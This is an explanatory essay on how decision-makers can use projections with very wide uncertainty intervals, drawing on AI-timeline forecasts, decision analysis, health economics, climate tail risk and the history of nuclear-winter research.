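# How decision-relevant is a projection with a very wide confidence interval?

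## What a wide interval says and when an estimate matters to a decision

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now publishes forecasts of AI progress, thinks there is an 80% chance that AI able to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive between 2027 and some year after 2050. He gives a 10% chance that it will arrive before that range and a 10% chance that it will arrive after. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord reports these figures in *Broad Timelines* (2026).

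Climate scientists publish ranges like this for future warming, epidemiologists for deaths in an outbreak, and central banks for inflation. Some span several decades or a factor of ten. Before a minister or a foundation can decide what to do with such a range, they need to know what kind of statement it is and which choice depends on it.

### Projections and forecasts

A projection is what a model implies if its stated assumptions hold. A forecast adds the claim that they will hold. An engineer who calculates that a reservoir will run dry in August if no rain falls has made a projection. If she also expects no rain, she has made a forecast. *Annex VII*, the glossary to the 2021 climate science report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives a similar definition, in which projections depend on assumptions that may or may not come true, such as those about future economic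 and technological development. Many climate scientists still use the two words loosely.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts are an example of how easily one turns into the other. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates the raw output of the AI Futures Project's model from the "all-things-considered" forecasts that Kokotajlo and his co-authors make by adjusting that output for what the model leaves out. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its authors had used a different assumption from the one its supplementary materials implied. Anyone who wants a forecast of what will actually happen now has to add a guess about slowdowns, which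 would make the dates later and probably widen the range.

### Kinds of interval

*Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, a guide by Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues for the US Climate Change Science Program, uses the example of someone who wants to know how much rain a garden will get next summer. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the gardener has records for 100 summers, with an average of 30 inches and a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far single summers stray from the average) of 6 inches.

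The long-run average has a standard error of 6/√100, or 0.6 inches. Its 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of 30, from roughly 28.8 to 31.2 inches. That precision is of little use to the gardener, who will get one summer rather than the average. The 95% prediction interval for a single summer is 30 ± 2 × 6 × √(1 + 1/100), or roughly 18 to 42 inches. Another century of records would narrow the confidence interval by almost a third but barely change the prediction interval.

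Strictly, the 95% in a confidence interval describes the method that produced it. If statisticians applied the method to many sets of records, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true average. The 95% is not the probability that the true average lies in this particular range. A credible interval does give that probability, as a degree of belief based on the data and on what the forecaster believed before seeing them. Kokotajlo's range is a credible interval for a future event, so it is also a kind of prediction interval. Its percentage is a degree of belief because nobody can rerun history to count how often expert-level AI arrives in 2031.

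The spread of a set of models is the range of answers produced when several groups each run their own model, and it has no probability attached. Models that share a mistake will agree with one another, so the IPCC cautions that model spread is not necessarily a full estimate of uncertainty, even when it is quantified. A full estimate also requires observations, physical constraints and expert judgement.

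Readers confuse these ranges partly because they look the same, whether written as two numbers with a percentage or drawn as bars on a chart. The Australian Treasury adds to the confusion by calling the ranges around its budget forecasts "confidence intervals", although they are ranges for how the economy and the budget will turn out. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomized experiments that presented the same scientific findings in different ways. It concludes that showing only the precision of an estimate can seriously mislead people, including experts, about how predictable individual outcomes are.

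People who complain that a projection has a very wide confidence interval nearly always mean a range that should contain the outcome itself with the stated probability. Strictly, this is a prediction interval or a credible interval. Here, "interval" refers to both.

### Where the width comes from

Some of the gardener's uncertainty is due to chance. Nobody can predict next July's storms today, and better science would help only up to a point because the climate system is chaotic. The IPCC notes that limits to prediction may remain even with arbitrarily accurate models and observations.

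Unknown inputs are a more tractable problem. The scale printed beside a backyard thermometer may have slipped, in an example from Morgan and colleagues, so that every reading comes out a little high, and the owner will never find out unless she checks it against a better instrument. Models have inputs like this, and a poorly measured one can do a lot of damage. The AI Futures Project offers a simple model of when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts from the present "uplift", U, the factor by which AI speeds those programmers up, and assumes that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate. If it doubles every d months, and the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait in months is

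d × log₂(19 / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give a wait of about 21 months. He treats 1.04, a figure from a study by the research group METR, as something like a lower bound for the uplift, while responses to an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 averaged 4. If only the uplift changes, the wait is about 44 months at 1.04 and about 13 months at 4.

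Now suppose the gardener's records are excellent, but rainfall in her region has been rising for decades. Better records will not fix her method, because it assumes that every summer is drawn from the same distribution. This is structural uncertainty, or doubt about whether the model is the right kind. It can be large. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, researchers who shared one dataset and one hypothesis produced 1,253 distinct statistical models, and greater methodological expertise did not make their results vary less. Forecasters sometimes adjust for this doubt by hand. Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors at the AI Futures Project, found that with his inputs the group's full model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly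 to account for unknowns that the model does not contain.

Finally, people have not yet made some of the choices that will shape the outcome. How much water the garden needs next summer depends on whether its owner puts in a lawn or gravel, and more rain data won't reveal which she will choose. Climate modellers handle this by running their models under several scenarios, each with its own path for emissions and usually no assigned probability. The AI Futures Project did something similar when it set aside government slowdowns. Setting choices aside can narrow a range without anyone having learned anything, so it helps to check which choices a published interval leaves out before comparing it with another.

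Research reduces uncertainty most when the uncertainty comes from unknown inputs, because people can usually measure those better, with a better thermometer or survey for example. Research can also show that a model has the wrong form, but finding the right form may take much longer, and until then the interval should be wider. Morgan and colleagues point out that research sometimes increases uncertainty by revealing unexpected complications. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the range for the automated coder, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, but that the range could easily widen, because the probability would spread over more distant years if progress looked slower than expected. Research can do little to reduce uncertainty that comes from chance or from choices people haven't made yet.

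### The decision threshold

People mostly consult forecasts to choose between actions. The National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006), a report on uncertainty in weather and climate forecasts, gives examples such as what to wear, whether to send out the snowploughs and whether to order an evacuation. Many of these are yes-or-no choices, often with a decision threshold, which is the value of the uncertain quantity at which the better choice changes from one option to the other. According to the report, some American transport agencies treat their roads at any chance of precipitation because the consequences of ice are so severe. Their threshold is close to zero, so a better forecast that raised the chance of snow from 30% to 40% would not change what they do.

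Suppose a town's engineers have worked out that raising its flood wall is worth the money if the highest flood of the next fifty years exceeds 4 metres, and not otherwise. A projection gives a 90% interval of 5 to 12 metres. This is imprecise, since the top of the range is more than twice the bottom, but every value in it is above 4 metres, so the town should raise the wall. If a much better model had instead given a 90% interval of 3.8 to 4.3 metres, the town wouldn't know whether to raise the wall, because the threshold falls inside the range.

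An estimate is decision-relevant if it can change which option people should choose, or show that the best option is the same for every plausible value. The range of 5 to 12 metres qualifies because no value in it is a reason to leave the wall alone. There is still a 10% chance of a flood outside the range, so a careful town would also consider how bad each mistake would be.

Relevance also depends on the question. The same range settles whether to raise the wall but helps very little in deciding how high, since a wall against 5 metres of water and a wall against 12 are quite different projects. The designers of Folsom Dam, upstream of Sacramento, faced the second, harder kind of question when the city was about a century old. According to the National Research Council, they used historical records to design for a 500-year flood, one with a 1 in 500 chance of happening in any given year.

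Kokotajlo's interval behaves in the same way. An official whose plans assume that expert-level AI cannot arrive before 2040 learns something definite from it, if she trusts it at all: Kokotajlo puts more than half of the probability before that date. Someone who wants to know whether a ten-year training programme will finish in time learns much less, because 2036 lies well inside the range. (Ord's own response is to plan for early and late arrival together.)

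### Four views of very uncertain projections

Some decision analysts hold that a wide interval can settle a choice, as it does for the flood wall, because the choice depends on where the range lies and how bad each error would be. Other defenders of uncertain models place less weight on the numbers than on the modeling itself, since even a rough projection may reveal a hazard nobody had considered or show which measurement is most worth making. Critics answer that such projections mislead their users, who tend to remember one figure and forget the range around it. Planners who work under deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities, prefer to use models to test plans rather than to predict. They look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none.

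Part of this disagreement is about facts. If stated intervals are well calibrated, so that 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time, the flood-wall reasoning is sound. If experts habitually make their ranges too narrow, the actual flood level may be on the other side of the threshold from the whole stated range. Part of the disagreement is about how results are displayed, since people who see only a model's median can form very different beliefs from people who see the whole spread. People also disagree about which institutions are competent and independent enough to review a model that nobody can yet check against events, and about what its makers must publish before a funder or government relies on it.

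## The case that a wide interval can still settle a choice

Decision analysts compare options by their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. They do not treat a wide interval as a reason to ignore a projection. The flood wall was an easy case because the whole range lay above the threshold, but their method also gives an answer when the threshold falls well inside the range.

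Suppose a chemical dump is leaking towards a city's reservoir. The city's engineers project median damage of 10 million dollars if nobody intervenes, with a 90% interval of 1 to 100 million. A contractor can seal the dump and prevent all of the damage. Whether the city should pay depends on the contractor's price and on the mean of the projected damage, which is well above the median.

The engineers' distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. Damage of more than ten times the median is then as likely as damage of less than a tenth of it, but the high outcomes add far more to the average than the low ones take away. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln 10 / 1.645, or about 1.40, and the mean is

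10 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 26.6 million dollars.

The city should seal the dump if the price is 2 million and should not if it is 200 million. Both answers are clear even though the engineers cannot estimate the damage to within a factor of ten in either direction. A price of 20 million is harder to judge. There is a 69% chance that the damage will be less than that, so an official who goes by the median will refuse to pay, while one who goes by the mean will pay because the mean is above 20 million.

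The case for the mean is easiest to see with a hundred such dumps. Sealing them all costs 2 billion dollars. Leaving them costs about 2.66 billion on average, although at some 69 of them the damage would have been cheaper than the seal. A city may have only one dump, but governments make many unrelated choices of this kind, and over many choices the averages dominate. (A small town that a 100-million-dollar bill would bankrupt has reason to pay even more than the mean, as people do when they buy insurance.)

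### Claxton's argument against waiting for significance

Health services face the same problem whenever a trial suggests, without proving, that a new treatment is better value than the old one. Under the usual statistical test, the difference is "significant" if, roughly speaking, one so large would seldom appear by chance were the treatments equal. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), the health economist Karl Claxton called such rules arbitrary and "entirely irrelevant" to the decision. He argued that a health service should choose the treatment with the higher mean net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant.

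Net benefit puts health and money on one scale. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a blog post on Claxton's paper, gives the formula for comparing two treatments as

INB = K × Δe − Δc,

where Δe is the average extra health that the new treatment brings, Δc is its average extra cost, and K is what the health service will pay for one more unit of health. To take invented figures, suppose a drug adds a tenth of a year of healthy life and costs £1,500 more than the old one, and the service will pay £20,000 for a healthy year. The incremental net benefit is then £500 per patient. If its 95% confidence interval runs from −£300 to £1,300, the result is not significant, and a cautious committee might keep the old drug.

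Claxton objects that keeping the old drug is also a choice, with an expected cost of £500 for every patient. The committee must pick one of the two and cannot suspend judgment as a scientist can. Which drug doctors already prescribe should not matter either. If the new drug had reached the market first, the committee would have kept it on the same evidence.

The demand for significance can also be impossible to meet. Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, imagine testing a statistical model on 600 patients to see how well it predicts which men have aggressive prostate cancer, so that the others can avoid a biopsy. For doctors who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, using the model would spare a net nine men in every hundred a biopsy, after allowing for missed cancers. That improvement narrowly misses statistical significance, and a study would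 need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of reaching it. For doctors with a 5% threshold, even 250,000 patients would probably be too few. While doctors waited for a significant result, men would keep having biopsies that are unnecessary according to the best available estimate.

Some official guidance reflects this way of thinking. According to *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, the University of York's account of its own influence, research there by Claxton and his colleagues helped shape the 2008 methods guide of NICE, the body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to fund. The guide required companies to submit a full probability analysis of costs and benefits, and recommended calculating the value of further evidence.

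### What perfect information would be worth

Claxton did not think uncertainty was unimportant. He separated the question of what to choose today from the question of whether to look for more evidence, and held that the spread of possible net benefits bears only on the second. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of information as the expected net benefit with the new information minus the expected net benefit without it. The upper limit is the expected value of perfect information, which is what a decision-maker would gain on average by learning the truth before choosing:

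EVPI = E[max over actions of net benefit] − max over actions of E[net benefit].

E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the outcome and then picks the best action for it. In the second, she has to pick one action before she knows the outcome.

When sealing the dump costs 20 million dollars, the city goes by the mean damage and seals it. If it could learn the true damage first, it would seal the dump only when the damage would exceed 20 million, and otherwise accept the loss. Its average cost would fall from 20 million to about 11.1 million, so perfect information is worth about 8.9 million.

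| Price of sealing (million dollars) | Better choice by the mean | Chance that damage exceeds the price | EVPI (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Seal | 87% | 0.1 |
| 20 | Seal | 31% | 8.9 |
| 200 | Leave | 1.6% | 2.9 |

The interval is the same in every row. At a price of 2 million, research is nearly worthless because almost nothing the city could learn would make it regret sealing the dump. At the highest price, the city is very likely to be right to leave the dump alone, but perfect information is still worth 2.9 million because the city loses hundreds of millions in the rare cases where it is wrong. Perfect information is worth most, about 13.7 million, at a price of 26.6 million, where sealing and leaving have equal expected costs.

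No real study would remove all of the city's uncertainty. Suppose that drilling test wells would remove half of the engineers' uncertainty, measured as the variance of the logarithm. The wells would be worth up to about $5.9 million at a price of $20 million, but only roughly $10,000 at a price of $2 million, which might not cover the cost of drilling. Part of the damage may also depend on next year's rainfall, which test wells cannot predict. An analyst who includes that uncertainty in the formula will overstate the value of research.

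In real evaluations too, the value of resolving uncertainty depends on the choice being made. U@Uni was an online programme to encourage healthy behaviour among new university students in Britain. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* estimates the value of perfect information at £39 per person for the decision to develop and implement the whole programme, or £18.3 million across one year's 464,891 new students. For the decision to roll it out, the estimate was £1.71 per person, presumably because development costs no longer counted. Funders can also use such figures to rank research topics.

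### When it pays to wait

Claxton's rule is for choices that nobody can postpone. If the city can wait, and cannot recover money spent on the seal, it has a third option, to investigate first and seal later if the results are bad. At a price of 20 million dollars, waiting for a perfect answer is worth up to 8.9 million dollars, minus the cost of the study and any damage during the delay. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open its option value. It is large when a decision is costly to reverse and new evidence could plausibly change it.

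Claxton and his colleagues at York later worked out what this means for medicine. *A comprehensive algorithm for approval of health technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out seven questions for a health service, and whether a treatment is expected to be cost-effective is only the first. Another is whether approval would commit money that the service cannot recover, for instance on a machine that will sit idle if later evidence counts against the treatment. *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies* (Griffin, 2010) also includes the cost of training doctors and the loss of credibility when an agency reverses itself. If these losses would be large, the right decision for a treatment that looks cost-effective may be to offer it "only in research", so that patients receive it within a study until the evidence improves.

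Approving a drug can also prevent the evidence from being collected. Once a health service pays for the drug, its manufacturer has less reason to fund another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to give half the patients in a trial something else. Griffin, Claxton and colleagues argue in *Dangerous omissions* (2011) that an agency in this position must weigh the benefit of immediate access against the value of the research that approval would rule out. Early approval may help current patients but leave later ones worse off. Claxton's two questions, what to choose and whether to learn more, are therefore separate in principle, but an agency sometimes has to answer them together.

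Wide uncertainty can also change the average outcome. If the damage from a flood rises with the square of its depth, a flood certain to be 2 metres deep does 4 units of damage. A flood equally likely to be 1 metre or 3 metres deep has the same average depth, but its average damage is (1 + 9)/2, or 5 units. An analyst who uses only the average depth will therefore underestimate the damage. *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality* (Glynn and Lomas, 2023) describes a similar effect in health economics, where averaging properly over uncertain inputs generally makes a new treatment look worse value. It also points out that a treatment with a very uncertain cost may displace more health elsewhere, because each further cut to a fixed budget falls on more valuable care. In both cases, a health service that cares only about the average has reason to prefer the more certain treatment.

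Others want to penalise uncertainty directly. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* (Ades, Davies and colleagues, 2025) explores rules for risk-averse decision-makers that mark a treatment down when the evidence for it is uncertain. Such rules do not always favour inaction. At the dump, the city knows the price of the seal but not the damage, so a dislike of uncertainty should make it more willing to build.

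In each of these exceptions, an analyst can estimate the benefit of delay and compare it with the losses from delay, without going back to the significance test. Vickers and colleagues warn that people have often used calls for further research to avoid acting at all, most notoriously on tobacco and pollution.

### The 5% above the interval

The 20-million-dollar decision has a more serious difficulty. The engineers' 90% interval leaves out a 5% chance that the damage will exceed 100 million dollars. Damage in those cases averages about 215 million, so they account for about 40% of the mean damage.

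Suppose an official treats the top of the interval as the worst case and discards every larger loss. The mean falls from 26.6 million to about 16.7 million, so sealing the dump for 20 million no longer looks worthwhile, even though the public still sees the same range of 1 to 100 million. If she instead counts every larger loss as exactly 100 million, perhaps because an insurer will pay the rest, the mean is 20.9 million and sealing is still slightly better.

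Modellers can unintentionally cut off the tails of a distribution. In *When tails wag the decision*, Garner and Keller (2017) started with 43 estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, each from a complex climate model. They ran these through simple models of temperature and sea level under a high-emissions scenario, and got a sea-level rise between 0.81 and 1.12 metres by 2100. They then did the same with other published probability distributions for climate sensitivity. Depending on the distribution, between 8.5% and 91.8% of the probability fell outside the range from the 43 estimates.

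Most of what it missed was at the low end, so the study does not show that climate models generally underestimate the worst outcomes. But the other distributions reached 1.25 metres, and engineers sometimes design sea defences to fail no more than once in thousands of years. For such defences, a small error in the upper tail can matter more than a large one in the middle.

The engineers at the dump could also get the interval right but be wrong about the tail beyond it. Even if everything below 100 million dollars stays as it was, along with the 5% chance of exceeding it, the mean depends on how fast the probability falls from there. If each doubling of the damage cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter of what it was, the mean is about 26 million, almost the same as before. If each doubling cuts the chance to 47% of what it was, the mean is about 77 million. If each doubling halves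 the chance, the mean is infinite, and a city that goes by the mean should pay any price. The published interval is identical in all three cases, and the engineers would need records of many enormous leaks to tell them apart.

### The dismal theorem

A tail in which probability falls this slowly is called a fat tail. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails could overwhelm the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

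Suppose the logarithm of people's future consumption, as a share of today's, follows a bell curve. Nobody knows how wide the curve is, because there are few observations of how the climate and the economy behave under great warming, so an analyst has to average over all the widths that the data allow. The result is a Student's t distribution, which has much fatter tails than a bell curve and so gives more probability to a collapse in consumption.

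Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about welfare, that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the usual formula its value is proportional to C^(−η), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. Since C is e^Y, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is proportional to

E[e^(−ηY)].

The expected value of an extra dollar of future consumption is finite under a bell curve of known width but infinite under a Student's t distribution, because as consumption approaches zero, the value of a dollar grows exponentially while the probability of such low consumption shrinks much more slowly. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up nearly everything they have to secure a little more consumption for the future.

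Weitzman did not recommend this. He made the answer finite by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, which in effect put a finite value on the survival of civilisation. He showed that the result depended heavily on this limit, and concluded that an economic analysis of climate change may depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes that the available data can hardly test.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough, people are averse enough to risk, and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the last condition unreasonable because it implies that society would spend almost unlimited sums to remove a tiny chance of ruin, such as that from a killer asteroid. People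 don't behave that way, and few would think they should.

In the same year, Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that a fat tail is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify drastic action. Once an analyst puts any upper limit on the value of an extra dollar, the infinity disappears, even if the tail is fat. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify spending more on prevention than a fat-tailed one, depending on the limit and on how damage rises with temperature.

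Nordhaus and Pindyck are right about the infinity, but under their replies the city still has to choose a maximum for the damage. In the version of the dump where each doubling of the damage only halves its probability, the mean is about 32 million dollars if the damage can never exceed 1 billion, and about 67 million if it could reach 1 trillion. The city should pay 20 million for the seal in either case, but if the seal cost 50 million, the choice would depend on a worst case that nobody has seen.

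A wide interval can still settle a choice when the price is far from the mean. At a price of 2 million, the city should seal the dump even if it ignores every loss above 100 million. At 200 million, it should leave the dump alone unless the true mean is more than seven times the engineers' figure, which would require a very fat tail and a very high limit. When the price is near the mean, the choice may depend on the shape of the tail, which the interval does not show.

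### The optimizer's curse and shrinkage

Suppose the city has ten dumps instead of one, can afford to seal only one of them, at 20 million dollars, and still takes the engineers' estimates at face value. Each dump will do exactly 10 million dollars of damage, so none is worth sealing, but nobody knows this. The engineers estimate each one separately, with errors as wide as the interval above. There is an even chance that the highest of the ten estimates will exceed 80 million. If it does, the city will seal that dump and believe it has saved at least 60 million, when it has actually lost 10 million.

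James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is likely to rank first partly because it is too high, so the option that looks best tends to disappoint. The effect is worst when some estimates are much less certain than others, because the least certain ones are the most likely to rank first by chance. A foundation that compares dozens of speculative causes and funds the one with the largest estimated benefit is highly vulnerable to this effect.

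Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a view of what such options are usually worth before anyone sees the new estimate. If both are bell curves, the combined estimate is a weighted average, with weights that depend on precision:

combined estimate = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose past projects of some kind have had benefits averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and an analyst estimates the benefit of a new one at 100 with a standard deviation of 100. Combining the estimate with this prior multiplies it by τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the prior and s that of the estimate. The result is 100 × 100 / (100 + 10,000), or about 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A rival project with an estimated benefit of 5 and a standard deviation of 5 shrinks to 4, so it is the better choice.

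This result is awkward for anyone who defends wide intervals, because the very uncertain estimate contributed almost nothing. But it does not refute Claxton's rule of choosing by expected payoff. The rule requires the mean of everything the decision-maker believes, and a raw estimate that ignores past experience is the wrong mean to use.

Shrinkage could reverse the city's hardest decision. Suppose the city's records of earlier leaks give a prior for the damage with a median of 1 million dollars and a 90% interval of 0.1 to 10 million. This prior is as wide as the engineers' estimate on a logarithmic scale, so the two get equal weight. Combining them gives a median of about 3.2 million and a mean of about 5.2 million. The city should still seal the dump if that costs 2 million, but no longer if it costs 20 million.

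That calculation is right only if the engineers had not already used the same records. If they gave a credible interval that took past leaks into account, shrinking it again counts the records twice. Before adjusting a projection, an official needs to know whether its makers already did, and published figures often leave this unclear.

She also needs a prior that she can defend. In the example with the estimate of 100, a prior with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 10 would give a combined estimate of 50 instead of 1. The narrower prior is also a very strong claim about the tail, since it implies that any given project has less than a 1 in 10²² chance of really being worth 100 or more. A city with records of fifty earlier leaks can check a claim like that against experience, at least roughly. For hazards without a record, such as nuclear winter, the choice of prior can largely determine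 the answer, which is one reason some planners prefer rules that don't use probabilities.

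## The case that uncertain projections reveal hazards and direct research

An analyst who compares expected payoffs can only count outcomes that somebody has thought of. Any other outcome gets a probability of zero, whatever its real chance, and careful work on tails and priors will not correct the omission. Some defenders of very uncertain models therefore argue that, even without accurate numbers, a modeller can show that a serious outcome is possible before anyone can say how likely it is.

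Proponents often add that the model shows which unknowns matter most, and so which measurements are worth paying for. This claim needs more support than the claim that an outcome is possible, and a modeller may well be able to support only the latter. To show that an outcome is possible, she needs one credible route from cause to effect, with every step consistent with physics and past measurements. To rank the unknowns, she needs a realistic range for each important input and a model that responds to each input roughly as the world does.

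### What it is worth to learn one thing

The expected value of perfect information is the value of learning everything at once. Research funders usually want to know what a single answer would be worth. Analysts call this the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. For an input X it is

EVPPI(X) = E over X of {max over actions of E[net benefit | X]} − max over actions of E[net benefit].

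Only the first term differs from the formula for perfect information. In that term, the decision-maker learns only X, then picks the action that does best on average.

At the leaking chemical dump, suppose the damage equals the amount leaked multiplied by the harm per tonne, and the engineers are unsure of both. Uncertainty about the amount accounts for 80% of the variance in the logarithm of the damage, and uncertainty about the harm per tonne accounts for the other 20%. If sealing the dump costs $20 million, learning the amount would be worth up to $7.9 million, and learning the harm per tonne up to $3.0 million. Together these exceed the $8.9 million that perfect information is worth, because either answer alone would sometimes change the city's decision. If sealing costs $2 million, learning the amount would be worth only about $55,000, and learning the harm per tonne almost nothing.

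Many modellers are not choosing between actions and just want a better estimate. For them, *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* treats inaccuracy itself as the loss. The EVPPI of X then becomes the expected fall in the variance of the result Y:

var(Y) − E[var(Y | X)].

One paper shows how an uncertain projection can direct research, using an artificial example adapted from a model of air pollution and health in São Paulo. With deliberately vague inputs, the model estimated that a cleaner transport system would prevent about 189 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of 196. Learning what share of the pollution came from traffic would cut the variance by 48%, and learning the background level of pollution would cut it by about 12%, but learning how strongly pollution causes lung cancer would cut it by only about 1%. The authors gave themselves ten working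 days, which they spent searching the literature on traffic and background pollution and combining what they found. They left the other seven inputs alone. The standard deviation fell to 132, and the estimate rose to 223 deaths.

An input can account for much of the variance and still be irrelevant to a decision. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, consider whether to build a flood detention basin on the Danube in Bavaria. In an unfinished version of their model, the basin costs €41.8 million and prevents an expected €48.5 million of damage, so the authorities should build it. Learning the true scale of indirect flood damage would be worth at most €215,000. Learning the exact height of the dikes would be worth about €200, and a coefficient for how fast water escapes through a broken dike, nothing.

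They then lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, which gives more weight to floods in the distant future. The basin's expected net benefit rose from €6.8 million to €27.7 million, and the value of learning any of the inputs fell to practically zero. Indirect damage still accounted for about a third of the variance in the estimate, but learning more about it was now very unlikely to change the decision to build.

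The unknowns that "matter most" may be the ones that widen the interval or the ones that could change a decision. Researchers who rank unknowns only by how much they widen the interval may spend years narrowing a range that doesn't affect anyone's decision.

Either ranking can go wrong if the modeller starts with ranges that are too narrow. The guide recommends generous ranges because overstating the uncertainty is the safer mistake. If research on an input looks worthless even with a generous range, the modeller can skip it with confidence. If she understates the uncertainty, she may wrongly conclude that no research is needed. In the extreme case, she leaves an input out of the model altogether. This in effect assumes that she knows it exactly, so a value-of-information calculation will assign no value to measuring it. Until 1982, people who studied the effects of nuclear war left out smoke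 in this way.

### How scientists found nuclear winter

In the mid-1970s the US National Academy of Sciences reported on the long-term effects of nuclear war. It considered the dust that explosions would throw into the stratosphere, but expected a much smaller effect on the climate than later studies did. It thought damage to the ozone layer was the only long-term effect that might be catastrophic worldwide. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much smoke burning forests and cities would produce, and concluded that it might leave plants with too little sunlight for weeks. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, recounts this early history in *Nuclear Winter* (1986).

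Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, calculated how far temperatures would fall, which Crutzen and Birks had not done. Their paper is known as TTAPS, after the initials of its five authors, who included the astronomer Carl Sagan. Some of them already had a model of volcanic dust. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the magazine *Parade*, wrote that it gave coolings of a fraction of a degree after large eruptions, in good agreement with measurements. For a nuclear war, they calculated each step from the explosions to the fires, the smoke, its rise into the atmosphere, the loss of sunlight and the cooling. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons, temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons might bring months of frost in summer. The TTAPS abstract describes the results as "necessarily imprecise" but the most probable effects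 as serious.

The public heard about nuclear winter from Sagan's article in *Parade* and from a conference before the paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983. The conference took place soon after the American invasion of Grenada that October. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account of the campaign, describes how reporters came home from Grenada with little to write about and took up the new story. In a policy article that cited the paper as "in press", Sagan (1983) already argued for cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below any level that could conceivably cause such a catastrophe.

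Sagan's proposal to limit arsenals required a rough estimate of where the danger begins, not just evidence that it was possible. GAO reported that research could not establish such a threshold. Most scientists thought any threshold would be a quantity of smoke and dust rather than a number of warheads, since the same weapons would produce very different amounts of smoke over an oil refinery and over a missile field.

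Other scientists found many flaws in the model. It averaged the climate over the globe and the year, so it had no seasons. It treated the planet as all land or all ocean, which left out the heat that oceans transfer to land. It also omitted the storm clouds that large fires create, which might wash out some of the smoke before it could spread.

In December 1984 the National Research Council published its own review, which the Pentagon had requested early in 1983, months before TTAPS appeared. The review assumed a 6,500-megaton war in summer. GAO gives the resulting fall in temperature over northern land as 50 to 77°F, but those are the Fahrenheit readings for 10 and 25°C, so somebody probably converted the change as if it were a temperature, and the Council's range was a fall of 10 to 25°C (18 to 45°F). The Council's scientists said the effects might be several times greater if the combatants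 exploded more of their weapons at ground level, which throws up more dust.

They did not place confidence in any of these figures and thought them useful only for indicating how serious the effects might be. But they found severe effects plausible and said that anyone analysing a nuclear war should take them into account. This is good evidence for the claim about possibility, because the reviewers accepted the hazard even though they did not trust the numbers and their sponsor had no obvious wish to hear bad news.

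### What the measurements of the 1980s changed

By 1986 scientists could state most of what they didn't know about nuclear winter as questions about fire: how much of a city would burn, how much smoke it would make, how large the particles would be, how high they would rise, and how much of the smoke would remain after the first few hours. The government had a plan for answering these questions, NOAA's *Interagency Research Report for Assessing Climatic Effects of Nuclear War* (1985), but not much money. According to GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, spending was about $3.5 million in fiscal 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986.

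Researchers burned plastics and stacks of wood in laboratories, and pools of fuel outdoors. They also studied an experimental forest fire in California, which Science Musings (1986) describes as an attempt to refine the assumptions behind TTAPS. In January 1990, *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and the other three members of the TTAPS team, compared the new measurements with the team's old inputs. The table gives some of the reported changes.

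| Quantity | TTAPS, 1983 | Estimate in 1990 | Effect of the change on cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material that could burn | First inventories | A half to a third as much in some categories, such as timber in buildings | Less |
| Soot, as a share of the fuel burned | About 0.5% | Five to six times as much | More |
| Share washed out at once by rain | 25–50% of smoke | 10–25% of soot at most | More |
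| Typical height of the smoke | Middle of the lower atmosphere | 4–6 km, much as before | Little |
| Average cooling over land | 10–25°C | 10–20°C | |

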